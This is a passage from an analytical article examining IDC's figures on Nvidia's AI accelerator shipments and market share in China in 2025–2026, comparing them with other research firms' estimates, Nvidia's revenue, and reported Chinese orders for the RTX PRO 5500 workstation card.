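
The summary at the top of 字母榜's article also wrongly states that T-Head and Kunlunxin together overtook Nvidia, though their combined share is 11%. The body of the article adds Huawei's 28% before making the comparison, which brings the three companies to 39%.

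IDC's percentages make it possible to work out the half-years of 2025, which show the decline better than a comparison of a full year with a half. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 44% fewer than a year earlier:

678,000 ÷ 0.56 = 1.21 million in the first half of 2025

2.2 million − 1.21 million = 0.99 million in the second half

The same method gives a total market of about 1.9 million chips in the first half of 2025 and 2.1 million in the second.

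| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 0.99 million | 0.68 million |
| Huawei | Over 300,000 | About 500,000 | 572,000 |
| Whole market | 1.9 million | 2.1 million | 2.0 million |
| Nvidia's share | 64% | 47% | 34% |

Nvidia's shipments had been falling for a year by the time of the headline, and Huawei had made most of its gain by the end of 2025. The 44% drop is also measured from an unusually high base, because Chinese companies were rushing to buy H20s in early 2025, before the US curbs. Compared with the second half of 2025, Nvidia's shipments fell by a little over 30%.

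IDC expects the decline in GPU shipments to slow. According to 劉, it forecasts that the whole Chinese market will grow by 19% in 2026 while GPUs decline by 9%. GPU shipments fell 26% in the first half, so a 9% decline for the year would require second-half shipments to be something like 10% higher than in the second half of 2025. IDC may expect more licensed H200s, more desktop cards, or more GPUs from Chinese makers.

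### Which products are in Nvidia's 678,000

凤凰网 noted that IDC gave no product list and didn't say whether B200s and B300s count. The press accounts don't define an accelerator either. They refer only to "data-center AI accelerators" for 2026 and, for 2025, to the "AI accelerator server market", measured in cards.

These labels allow two counting methods. IDC could count by product, including only chips that their makers sell for data centers. An H20 would then count, and a GeForce card never would. Or IDC could count by use, including any card that a manufacturer ships inside an AI server. A workstation card would then count if it shipped in a server, but not if it was in a desktop computer.

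Nvidia's own sales figures help to choose between them. *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov, 2025) reported that Chinese companies had spent more than $16 billion on H20s in the first quarter of 2025. At $10,000 to $12,000 each, that would be 1.3 million to 1.6 million chips. Even that is well below the 2.2 million Nvidia cards that IDC counted for the year. Much of the $16 billion must have been orders rather than deliveries, because Nvidia later reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion, or roughly 400,000 chips, for the quarter that ended in April 2025. It sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the following quarter and only about $50 million worth in the one after that.

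IDC's figures nevertheless imply almost a million Nvidia units in the second half of 2025. The same problem arises in the first half of 2026. As late as May, Nvidia had earned nothing from H200s in China and the first sizeable deliveries were still to come, so products other than H200s must make up most of the 678,000.

There are four candidates:

- Old stock. A server maker could have bought H20s in early 2025 and shipped them in finished servers months later. If IDC counts servers as they leave the factory, this would move chips from one period to the next. It can't explain the 2025 total, though, and by mid-2026 H20s were scarce.
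- Smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, and one B300 counts as more than two of those. Supply then shrank after the American prosecution in March 2026. Smugglers probably delivered tens of thousands of chips in the half-year, perhaps somewhat more, and IDC would have trouble seeing them.
- Weaker data-center cards. Nvidia designed two, the L20 and the L2, to stay below the US limits of 2023. It could go on selling them without a licence, but it doesn't publish how many it sells.
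- Gaming and workstation cards in servers.

The first two are too small to fill the gap, so most of the 678,000 are probably L20s, L2s and desktop cards. IDC therefore more likely than not counted a substantial part of the million. The L20 is the weak point in this argument, because several hundred thousand of them would leave little room for anything else.

Workstation cards are more likely to be in the count than gaming cards. Large server makers sell machines with workstation cards under their own brands, and a research firm can track those sales. Sales by a workshop that moves RTX 5090s onto new boards for a small cloud company are much harder to track.

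A remark from Huawei also suggests that part of Nvidia's business is hard to track. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in mid-September that Nvidia's share in China was difficult to work out. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that Xu thought Huawei's Ascend chips had probably overtaken Nvidia's, based on the data Huawei could collect. IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead by 106,000 chips. Huawei benefits from claiming the lead, and Xu may have meant a later period. But if the two counts cover similar months, IDC's includes at least 100,000 Nvidia chips that Huawei's leaves out, and desktop cards would be easy to miss.

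### How the share changes with the assumptions

Comparing a year of purchases with half a year of shipments requires an assumption about how many of the million cards fall in January to June 2026. Assuming an even spread over twelve months gives 500,000, which the table uses for three illustrative cases.

| Cards that IDC already counted | Nvidia's total | Whole market | Nvidia's share | Other Nvidia chips in IDC's count |
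|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500,000 | 678,000 | 2.008 million | 34% | 178,000 |
| Half of them | 928,000 | 2.258 million | 41% | 428,000 |
| None | 1.178 million | 2.508 million | 47% | 678,000 |

The missing cards count toward both Nvidia's sales and the total market. Adding them only to Nvidia's sales gives a market share of 1.178 ÷ 2.008, or 59%, instead of 47%.

The million GPUs were bought over twelve months, but IDC's shipment figures cover only six, so adding the full million to them gives a misleading market share. Nvidia would have 1.678 million out of 3.008 million, or 56%, which is almost exactly its share for 2025. This mismatch alone could lead a reader to conclude that Nvidia had lost no share and that IDC had simply overlooked the desktop cards.

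The period that the million covers is itself uncertain, so the next table varies the number of cards in the half-year.

| If the million covers | Cards in January to June 2026 | Other Nvidia chips, if IDC counted every card | Nvidia's share, if IDC counted none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, as a running total | 250,000 | 428,000 | 41% |
| Twelve months | 500,000 | 178,000 | 47% |
| January to September 2026 | 667,000 | 11,000 | 50% |

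In the last row, if companies bought the million GPUs between January and September and IDC counted every card, only 11,000 units would remain for all the L20s, leftover H20s and smuggled chips in China. That is very unlikely, so either the purchases began earlier or IDC did not count some of the cards.

Nvidia's share stays below the 64% it had in the first half of 2025 in all of these cases. Reaching that level would take about 1.6 million uncounted cards in six months, more than the whole reported purchase. Readers can therefore accept the decline in market share without knowing what IDC counts.

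The decline in shipments is less certain. If IDC counted none of the 500,000, Nvidia's actual total was 1.178 million, only 3% below the 1.21 million of a year earlier. Most of the 44% drop would then reflect a change in which products Chinese companies bought. This comparison understates the decline, since Chinese companies presumably bought some desktop cards in early 2025 too, and a count that excluded them in 2026 would also have excluded them then. If they bought 200,000 in the earlier half-year, for instance, the decline would be 16%.

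A supplier can also sell a great deal while its share falls, because share depends on everyone else's sales. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, sales of non-GPU chips rose by about 450,000 units, while Nvidia's fell by about 530,000. Five hundred thousand desktop cards would be a quarter of the market, but still not enough to replace the H20s that Nvidia could no longer sell. Among GPUs alone, Nvidia's share was 68%, down from around 90%.

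### Units, money and computing power

IDC's 34% is based on unit counts, so a $2,400 gaming card counts as much as a B300, which cost about $125,000 in China (one-eighth of the price of a server). A share of sales revenue or computing power could be much higher or lower.

This comparison of Nvidia with Huawei uses rough averages for Huawei's chips, because Huawei sells several models. The price is about $15,000 per chip, based on 字母榜's report that Alibaba and Tencent had reserved more than 450,000 Ascend 950PR chips in orders worth over 47.5 billion yuan. The computing power is the Ascend 910C's total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,000. The mixes of models that make up Nvidia's 678,000 chips are invented.

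| What Nvidia's 678,000 might be | Nvidia's share of units | Of money | Of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090D V2 gaming cards only | 54% | 16% | 32% |
| RTX PRO 6000D workstation cards only | 54% | 36% | 32% |
| 628,000 RTX PRO 6000Ds and 50,000 B300s | 54% | 55% | About 45% |

These are shares of the two companies' combined total, not of the whole market. Nvidia leads Huawei in units in every row, but if it sold only desktop cards, it had about a third of the computing power and between a sixth and a third of the money. Adding 50,000 smuggled B300s puts Nvidia ahead on money. Because so few chips can change the result, it matters that IDC doesn't mention the B200 or B300.

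Revenue shares also have a weakness, because they change with prices. In *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, an IDC release on the second quarter of 2026, Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) attributed 52% revenue growth to higher prices as well as larger shipments. When the RTX PRO 6000D doubled in price in China, Nvidia's business in that card, measured by revenue, would have doubled even if the number of cards had stayed the same.

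Of the three measures, computing power is the best for assessing China's AI capacity, and revenue is the best for assessing Nvidia's finances. Unit share is the easiest to estimate, which is probably why news reports cite it most often.

### Why other estimates of the share are so much lower

In October 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share in China had fallen from 95% to zero. Bernstein, an investment research firm, forecast about 8% for 2026. Neither figure is close to IDC's 34%, and other research firms' estimates vary just as widely.

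| Source | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | 34%, Nvidia | Number of data-center AI accelerators, first half of 2026 |
| TrendForce | 21%, all foreign suppliers | AI servers, forecast for 2026 |
| TrendForce | Just over 10%, all foreign suppliers | "High-end" AI chips, forecast for 2026 |
| Bernstein | About 8%, Nvidia | AI chips, forecast for 2026 |
| Huang | Effectively zero, Nvidia | Advanced data-center chips that Nvidia sells to China |

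Huang's statement concerns the chips that the export controls affect. In an Associated Press interview relayed in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), he again said Nvidia's share was about 95% before the controls "banned Nvidia out of China". For the controlled chips, a share near zero was about right until August 2026. Even after H200s began to arrive, Nvidia executives put the revenue from them at less than 1% of the company's data-center sales, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. Huang's statement leaves out gaming cards, workstation cards and smuggled chips. He also uses it to argue for looser controls, so Nvidia has little reason to correct the impression that it sells nothing in China.

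If Huang is right about advanced chips and IDC is right about units, nearly all of the 678,000 must be something other than licensed advanced chips. This suggests that IDC counted desktop cards, L20s or both.

Bernstein's 8% is a forecast, so it could have been wrong. It could also be consistent with IDC's 34% of units if it refers to revenue. If other suppliers sold their 1.33 million accelerators for $15,000 each in the first half of 2026, they made $20 billion in sales. Nvidia would then have an 8% share with sales of $1.7 billion, or about $2,600 for each of its 678,000 chips, which is close to the price of an RTX 5090D V2. Both shares could therefore be right if Nvidia sold almost nothing except gaming cards. That is an extreme case, and the $15,000 price is probably too high, since many Chinese chips are cheaper than Huawei's. More likely, Bernstein was forecasting sales of data-center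 chips and left out desktop cards.

Two estimates for 2026 from TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, show the effect of definitions most clearly. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported TrendForce's forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Less than two months later, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projected that Chinese products would take nearly 90% of the high-end market, leaving foreign suppliers little more than 10%. Doubts about H200 deliveries may explain part of the difference, but the restriction to the high-end market probably explains more, because it would exclude most of what Nvidia could still sell without a licence.

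The 2025 figures are the best to compare, since all the chips had shipped by the time the firms published them. IDC gave Nvidia and AMD a combined share of 59%, while TrendForce gave all foreign suppliers 34%. That 25-point gap is too large to come from ordinary counting errors, so IDC must include many foreign chips that TrendForce leaves out.

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm and news outlet, also uses a different cutoff for Chinese chips. It estimates that Chinese suppliers will ship 2.123 million "high-end cloud AI accelerators" in 2026, up 136% from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, when IDC counted 1.65 million accelerators of all grades from Chinese suppliers. If both firms are right, nearly half of the Chinese chips in IDC's count were below what DIGITIMES considers high-end. IDC's count may well include lower-end Nvidia cards too.

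A Morgan Stanley estimate doesn't fit this pattern. In a research note of 8 October 2026, which Southern Metropolis Daily relayed, the bank estimated that China would meet 45% of its own need for AI chips in 2026, up from 35% in 2025. More than half would still come from abroad. The bank may measure money or computing power, and it may include data centers that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Either would raise the foreign share.

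People can therefore cite 8% to argue that Nvidia has lost China, or 34% to argue that China still depends on it. Each figure needs to be given with its measure, and figures from different firms shouldn't be presented as a trend. For example, comparing IDC's 55% for 2025 with Bernstein's 8% for 2026 would suggest a collapse that neither firm has described.

### Checking the million against Nvidia's accounts

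Nvidia reports its revenue by product type and by region. If a million cards would have brought in more than the company earned from all its gaming and workstation products, either the reported purchase is wrong or Nvidia records the sales elsewhere.

The table uses the same invented mixes of cards as the conversion into H200s and values each card at its launch price: $999 for an RTX 5080, about $2,400 for an RTX 5090D V2 and $7,000 for an RTX PRO 6000D. In the fiscal year ending in January 2026, Nvidia earned about $16.0 billion from gaming and $3.2 billion from professional visualization, which includes workstation cards.

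| A million cards made up of | Value of gaming cards | Share of gaming revenue | Value of workstation cards | Share of workstation revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080s only | $1.0 billion | 6% | None | None |
| 70% RTX 5080, 20% RTX 5090D V2, 10% RTX PRO 6000D | $1.2 billion | 7% | $0.7 billion | 22% |
| Half RTX 5090D V2, half RTX PRO 6000D | $1.2 billion | 8% | $3.5 billion | 109% |
| RTX PRO 6000Ds only | None | None | $7.0 billion | 219% |

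A purchase made up mostly of gaming cards would fit easily within Nvidia's reported gaming revenue. Even a million RTX 5090D V2s, at $2.4 billion, would be only 15% of a year's gaming revenue. Nvidia's accounts can't confirm such a purchase, because sales of that size wouldn't stand out among sales to players around the world.

Sales of half a million RTX PRO 6000Ds would have exceeded Nvidia's entire workstation revenue, even before counting sales to other countries. That is evidence against a mix with so many expensive workstation cards, but it doesn't rule one out, for three reasons.

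Nvidia receives less than the price a buyer pays because it sells many of its GPUs to partner companies that build the cards, and those companies and the distributors each take a margin. If Nvidia gets 70% of the price, it receives about $2.5 billion for the half a million cards, or 77% of the category, which is arithmetically possible but still implausibly high.

If the companies bought their cards between October 2025 and September 2026, the fiscal year also covers only about four of those months. Workstation revenue rose from about $760 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025 to about $1.3 billion in the next. Four quarters at that level would bring in more than $5 billion. Chinese demand may have contributed to the increase, but the category also includes a small desktop AI computer that Nvidia began selling in October 2025.

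Finally, Nvidia may record workstation cards for servers as data-center revenue. Its data-center sales exceeded $190 billion in the same fiscal year, so another $3.5 billion would be less than 2% of the total, and nobody outside the company would notice it.

Nvidia's quarterly reports for the rest of 2026 match the dates better. A reader could repeat the check by adding up the four quarters that end in October 2026, after confirming that Nvidia still divides its revenue into the same categories.

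Nvidia's regional revenue figures are of limited use here. Shilov gives its revenue from China and Hong Kong as $17.11 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. A million cards would cost $1 billion to $7 billion in total, or 6% to 41% of that revenue, so a purchase on this scale is possible. But the $17.11 billion covers every product, mostly data-center chips that Nvidia could still sell at the time, and it predates the purchases.

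A more serious problem is that the region listed in Nvidia's accounts may not be where the cards end up. Nvidia's revenue from Singapore rose from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years. Shilov reports that many observers suspect some of those GPUs were smuggled to countries such as China. Nvidia says most of the revenue comes from customers who use Singapore offices to handle their invoices, and that the products nearly always go somewhere else. In both cases, the revenue is recorded under Singapore while the chips are in another country.

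Gaming cards have the same problem because several of the largest card makers, including Asus, MSI and Gigabyte, are Taiwanese. When one of them buys GPUs from Nvidia, builds cards and sells them through a distributor in Shenzhen, Nvidia may record the sale under Taiwan. The error can also go the other way, when a distributor in Hong Kong buys cards from Nvidia and sells them in Southeast Asia.

The China figure in Nvidia's accounts therefore cannot confirm or rule out the reported purchase of one million GPUs. Nvidia's sales by product category are a better test, and they are consistent with the report if most of the cards were gaming models. If most were expensive workstation cards, Nvidia would have to have recorded many of them as data-center sales.

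## Comparing the purchases with the later orders for the RTX PRO 5500

A week after the million-card story, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, and that orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million. Nvidia had only unveiled the card in mid-September (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*) and had not begun to deliver it, so these orders don't confirm that Chinese companies had already bought a million cards.

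### Who told Reuters what

Reuters relied on three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous because they were not authorized to speak to the media. Not all three supported every statement. The table combines the Reuters text with details that Stan relayed.

| Statement | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million cards | Two |
| The cards cost about $11,400 each | Two |
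| All Chinese orders exceed 6 million | Two |
| Nvidia cannot guarantee that it will fill the orders | Three |
| Buyers plan to use the cards mainly for inference | Three |
| Nvidia will give much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next data-center platform, from 2027 | Two |
| Partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested | One |
| Nvidia can make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027 | One |

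The supply forecasts matter more than the order numbers for a comparison with cards that companies have already bought, but they are less well supported because each comes from one person. ChinaTechNews' *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026) reports that none of the three big buyers responded to Reuters and that TSMC declined to comment.

Reuters described the $35 billion as a "potential" value, but Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* described it as money the companies had "reportedly spent". If Nvidia fills 10% of the orders, the companies will spend about $3.5 billion.

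### How many cards Nvidia may deliver

On 4 November Bloomberg reported a much lower forecast, citing people familiar with the matter. Chinese buyers expected to receive "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" of their orders over the next few months, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) gives the period as four months and says several thousand cards would arrive by the end of 2026 and tens of thousands around February. It also cites an estimate of 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, which could change with Nvidia's production capacity.

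The $35 billion in the Reuters story covered three companies, while Bloomberg's total of $70 billion covers all Chinese buyers. Bloomberg's total matches the six million cards that Reuters had already reported, which come to $68.4 billion at $11,400 each. The two stories therefore don't show that orders doubled in two weeks, although Tom's Hardware presented the $70 billion as a rise from the $35 billion.

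The percentages convert into cards as follows:

5% of 6,000,000 = 300,000

10% of 6,000,000 = 600,000

1% of 6,000,000 = 60,000

| Figure | Cards | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million-card story | More than 1 million | Purchases of several models | "A single year", in the headline only |
| Chinese orders | More than 6 million | Requests for the RTX PRO 5500 | Up to 20 October 2026 |
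| 5% to 10% of those orders | 300,000 to 600,000 | Expected deliveries | Not stated |
| 1% of those orders | About 60,000 | Expected deliveries | November 2026 to early March 2027 |
| Estimate relayed by Europa Press | 700,000 | Expected deliveries | Up to the end of 2027 |

The right comparison is between the purchases and the expected deliveries. The million cards purchased are about 17 times the deliveries expected by early March, and 1.7 to 3.3 times what Chinese buyers would get if Nvidia filled 5% to 10% of the orders. Comparing the million with the six million ordered would suggest that Chinese buying is about to grow sixfold, but deliveries of this card may not reach a million before 2028.

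The forecasts of 1% and of 5% to 10% probably cover different periods, although Nvidia could instead have cut its estimate in the two weeks between the stories. Reuters gave no period for the 5% to 10%, but its other supply forecast was for 2027, so the percentage probably refers to that year too. The estimate of 700,000 cards, or just under 12% of the orders, supports this reading. If 60,000 cards arrive by early March, another 640,000 would have to follow in the remaining ten months of 2027. Average deliveries would rise from 15,000 to 64,000 a month, which is plausible for a product that is only starting production. Even the higher rate is below the average of 83,000 a month for a million purchases in twelve months.

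Applying the 5% to 10% to all six million cards is a guess, because 권 writes that Nvidia gave this warning to some of its customers, and others may have heard a different number.

It is also unclear whether the 700,000 refers to one buyer's deliveries or to deliveries across China. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), a brief retelling of the Bloomberg story, attributes the figure to an internal projection by one of the main buyers. The projection is more likely to cover the whole country, because the three largest buyers ordered an average of about a million cards each. If one of them expected 700,000 for itself, it would be expecting to receive most of its order, which conflicts with everything else in the two stories.

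Nvidia probably plans to make far fewer than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards in 2027, a number the source gave only as a maximum. If it made that many and China received 700,000, more than two million would go to other countries. Customers there can buy the RTX PRO 6000, which has more and faster memory, so it is hard to see who would want so many of the weaker card. Europa Press reports that Nvidia is giving priority to more advanced chips with higher profit margins.

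Nvidia declined to discuss shipments with Bloomberg, but its spokesperson blamed Chinese import limits as well as American export rules. Deliveries could therefore fall below these forecasts even if the factories produce enough cards.

Nvidia had told customers to expect samples in December 2026. There seem to be no reports that they had arrived by 5 December, though a delivery to a few customers could easily go unreported. In mid-November TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reported a listing for the card at $17,999, 58% above the price in the Chinese orders. The seller may not have had any cards. The price is also odd, since Nvidia's official price for the better RTX PRO 6000 was $16,000 in August.

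### Why buyers order more than they need

When a supplier cannot fill every order, it often divides its stock in proportion to the orders. This gives each buyer a reason to order more than it needs. Suppose Nvidia has 150,000 cards for three companies that need 100,000 each.

1. If all three order what they need, Nvidia can fill half of each order, and each company gets 50,000 cards.
2. If one company orders 300,000 and the others still order 100,000, total orders are 500,000 and Nvidia can fill 30% of them. The first company gets 90,000 cards and the others get 30,000 each.
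3. The other two learn from this and also order 300,000. Total orders are now 900,000, Nvidia can fill a sixth of them, and each company is back to 50,000 cards.

Orders have tripled, although the companies neither need nor receive more cards than before. Supply-chain researchers call this shortage gaming. It can escalate, because each round of larger orders lowers the share that Nvidia can fill, which encourages companies to order even more.

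In the extreme case, if every Chinese buyer expected to receive only 10% of its order and so ordered ten times what it needed, the orders for six million cards would represent a need for 600,000. If no buyer exaggerated, the need would be six million. The actual need is presumably somewhere in between, but the order total alone is not enough to narrow the range.

Electricity use provides a rough check on the orders. At 600 watts each, six million cards could draw 3,600 megawatts before cooling, or about 15% of the data-center capacity that Everlyn and colleagues counted in all of China. Chinese companies could build or free up that much capacity over several years, but they would struggle to do it in 2027 for one model of workstation card. The three largest buyers' orders would also take up about a third of their combined capital spending for 2026, which must also cover buildings, networks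 and other chips.

Buyers had good reason to expect rationing before they ordered the RTX PRO 5500. Early in 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 data-center chips at around $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Capital Brief, citing a news agency report. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had together received about 20,000, or about 1% of the total ordered. Export licences and Beijing's approvals caused most of that shortfall, but a purchasing manager would still learn to expect fewer chips than ordered.

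The industry ministry's September survey of planned RTX PRO 5500 purchases may have given companies another reason to exaggerate. A company that expected officials to approve only part of its request would ask for more than it wanted.

Spare cards would also be easy to sell. In October a Chinese online shop was taking advance orders for the RTX PRO 5500 at 89,999 yuan, or roughly $12,900. A company that paid $11,400 for a card could make about $1,500, before costs, by reselling it at that price.

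Strict payment terms are the main defence against exaggerated orders. Reuters' *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China* reported that Nvidia demanded full payment in advance for the H200 and allowed no cancellations, refunds or changes. A company that must pay $27,000 per chip upfront will think carefully before tripling its order, although one of the sources said that some clients could offer insurance or assets as security instead of cash. It isn't clear whether Nvidia set similar terms for the RTX PRO 5500. If it did, the six million figure would be a much better measure of demand, so the most useful detail in any later report would be whether buyers had to pay a deposit or the full price in advance.

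The order total can also count the same demand twice. The three big companies account for about half of the six million cards ordered, and some of the other customers probably plan to rent computing power to those three. If ByteDance orders 100,000 cards and a rental firm orders another 100,000 in the hope of serving ByteDance, the total rises by 200,000, though ByteDance may need only 100,000.

### A signed contract for 20,000 cards

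Tansun Technology, a listed company, disclosed a purchase of 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s, which is firmer evidence. The company mainly makes software for banks, but it has moved into renting out computing power, including to large internet companies and AI developers.

The company first announced the deal on 9 October, and its shares closed 12.38% higher that day. A reporter for the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 asked why it had not made a formal disclosure, and the company replied that it would do so if the deal met the threshold. The formal announcement followed on 13 October. 第一财经's *豪购2万张英伟达GPU，300872，股价大涨* (2026) estimated the cost at 1.6 billion to 2.4 billion yuan, based on the prices of similar cards. The price in the Reuters story gives the low end of that range:

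20,000 × $11,400 = $228 million, or about 1.6 billion yuan

Tansun had 508 million yuan in cash at the end of June, enough for less than a third of the cards even at that price. It made a loss in 2025, and the purchase would cost about as much as its revenue for that year, or more. Tansun said the long delivery period would give it time to raise the money, and that it could reuse funds because the cards would arrive in batches.

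Besides delays and shortages, the formal announcement warned that the cards could perform worse than promised and that maintenance support could be inadequate, according to 证券时报's *天阳科技拟采购2万张英伟达GPU产品*. The seller, identified only as "Company X", would not be liable for breach of contract if it delivered fewer cards than planned. At the fill rates in the news reports, Tansun would get 1,000 to 2,000 cards (5% to 10% of the order) or 200 cards (1%).

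The liability term supports the Reuters account of supply. A seller that expected plenty of cards would have little need for one, and Tansun disclosed it a week before Reuters reported Nvidia's warnings. But the contract covers only a third of one percent of the six million orders. The jump in Tansun's share price also shows that a company can benefit from announcing a large purchase well before it has the money for it.

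### What the orders add to the one-million claim

The orders make strong Chinese demand for desktop cards more credible. They come largely from companies that China Money Network named as buyers of Nvidia's workstation cards. Even if buyers exaggerated their needs tenfold, they wanted about 600,000 cards of one model, so they could plausibly have bought a million cards of several models over a year.

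This evidence is strongest for the second half of 2026. In September 2025, some of the same companies turned down the very similar RTX PRO 6000D. If the year in the headline began that autumn, demand in its first months may have been much weaker than the later orders suggest.

The orders do not confirm that anyone bought a million cards, because companies would place large orders whether they had obtained a million and still needed more or had tried to buy a million and obtained only 200,000. The two stories may also not be independent, since the Financial Times' insiders and Reuters' sources work in the same trade and could include some of the same people.

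The delivery forecasts suggest that the million cards Tom's Hardware reported were mostly gaming cards. Nvidia may need until the end of 2027 to supply China with 700,000 RTX PRO 5500s, despite orders for several times that number, so it would be surprising if it had already delivered a million comparable workstation cards in a single year. This isn't conclusive, because production in 2026 had to compete less with Rubin. But Nvidia makes gaming cards in much larger numbers, and a total made up mostly of them also fits its reported revenue better.
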